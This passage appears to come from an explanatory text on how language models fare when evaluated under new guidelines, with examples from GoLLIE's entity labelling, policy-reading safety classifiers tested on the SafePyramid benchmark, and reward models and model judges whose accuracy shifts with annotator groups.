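| MultiNERD: time | Specific periods, including years | 1.4 | 3.5 |

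The low score for "time" is mostly an expected failure, because GoLLIE labelled years as times, as the guideline required, but the annotators did not. If a model left years unlabelled despite this guideline, that might suggest it had seen the annotations.

The errors on political parties are different because the prompt defined a separate label for parties. GoLLIE still often labelled them as organisations, as its training datasets had done. These errors are failures of the model because the correct rule was in its input, although its training data may have partly caused them. Sainz and colleagues think that more varied datasets would help.

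GoLLIE labelled many scientists only as persons. Sainz and colleagues note that this is not technically incorrect, since every scientist is a person. But the guidelines GoLLIE received reserved "person" for people who were not scientists, so the label was wrong under those guidelines.

### Safety policies that a model reads as it runs

Companies use safety classifiers, often called guardrails, to check conversations between users and language models. Many of these classifiers have a built-in list of harms. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard used six categories in an early version and thirteen hazards in a later one, and each version was trained and tested under its own list. A company with different rules would have to retrain such a classifier or expect failures.

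OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, reads a company's policy as part of its input. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it and other models on 1,000 artificial conversations. Each conversation came with three policies, and the model had to list every rule the conversation violated.

The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The third had a similar structure but used a fictional framework with invented concepts. A model could not have learned these concepts before the researchers invented them, which partly solves the problem of unknown training data. But the test is now public, so later models may train on it.

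The table shows how often a model listed exactly the right set of violated rules.

| Model and method | Independent rules (about 16) | With exceptions and conditions (about 29) | Invented framework (about 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
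| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match becomes a stricter criterion as the list of rules grows. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule independently, its scores in the first row would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule for the first two policies and 94% for the third. Its fall from 54% to 35% could therefore come entirely from the longer list. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the same calculation gives 94%, 87% and 83%, so its judgements did get worse.

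When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that affected it, most of its disadvantage on the first two policies disappeared. Its main difficulty there was combining many rules. Their comparison of specialised and general models is also more recent than the one in BOSS, and fairer, because both kinds of model received the same written rules. Both still did badly on the invented framework.

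Zhang and colleagues also examined the errors. When the input contained independent rules, models often misapplied them by reacting to a keyword regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker had rejected the idea. When the rules in the input had exceptions, models often applied an exception because a single phrase seemed relevant, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting tested improved its average score on the invented framework by 14.5 points, on a more lenient measure that allows some mistakes. The model's training was the same at both settings, so its errors at lower effort show that it used an unfamiliar policy unreliably with less computation, not that it had failed to learn how to use one.

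Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models decided which rules each conversation violated. Experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed. If 1% of the labels were wrong, with errors independent of one another, a reader who judged every rule correctly in a 33-rule policy would match all 33 labels only about 72% of the time.

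### Reward models and model judges

Language models are also trained on judgements about which of two replies is better, and they increasingly make these judgements themselves. A reward model predicts which reply people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. A model judge, such as GPT-4o in the LENS study, compares the two replies directly. In both cases the input x is a prompt with two replies, and the label y is which reply is preferred.

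Preferences can differ between groups of people, so the group is an omitted variable. Suppose 70% of one group prefer a blunt reply to a tactful one, and only 30% of another group do. If the first group makes up 80% of the source annotators and 20% of the target users, the share who prefer the blunt reply changes from

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

to

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

A reward model that has perfectly learned the majority preference in the source predicts the preferred reply 62% of the time in the source and 38% in the target. The whole 24-point drop is expected, even though the prompts and replies are the same. Given the group, the model could be right 70% of the time in both.

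Two people from the same group would agree about these replies only 58% of the time, and two people from different groups 42% of the time. Developers need to compare a reward model's score with agreement among the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict, because even 70% may look poor if they expect one correct answer.

These percentages are invented. Real differences may be harder to correct if they run in opposite directions for different kinds of text, as in Sap and colleagues' toxicity ratings.

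Replacing people with a single model judge can hide disagreement between groups. A judge that always applies one standard will give consistent verdicts across groups whether or not the groups agree.

A developer could describe the intended users and their standards in the judge's prompt, then use human preferences from each group to test whether the judge follows the description. If the description includes a preference for blunt replies and the judge still favours tactful ones, the judge has made an error, as GoLLIE does when it labels political parties as organisations. A disagreement with the users may be an expected failure if the prompt never mentions what they want.
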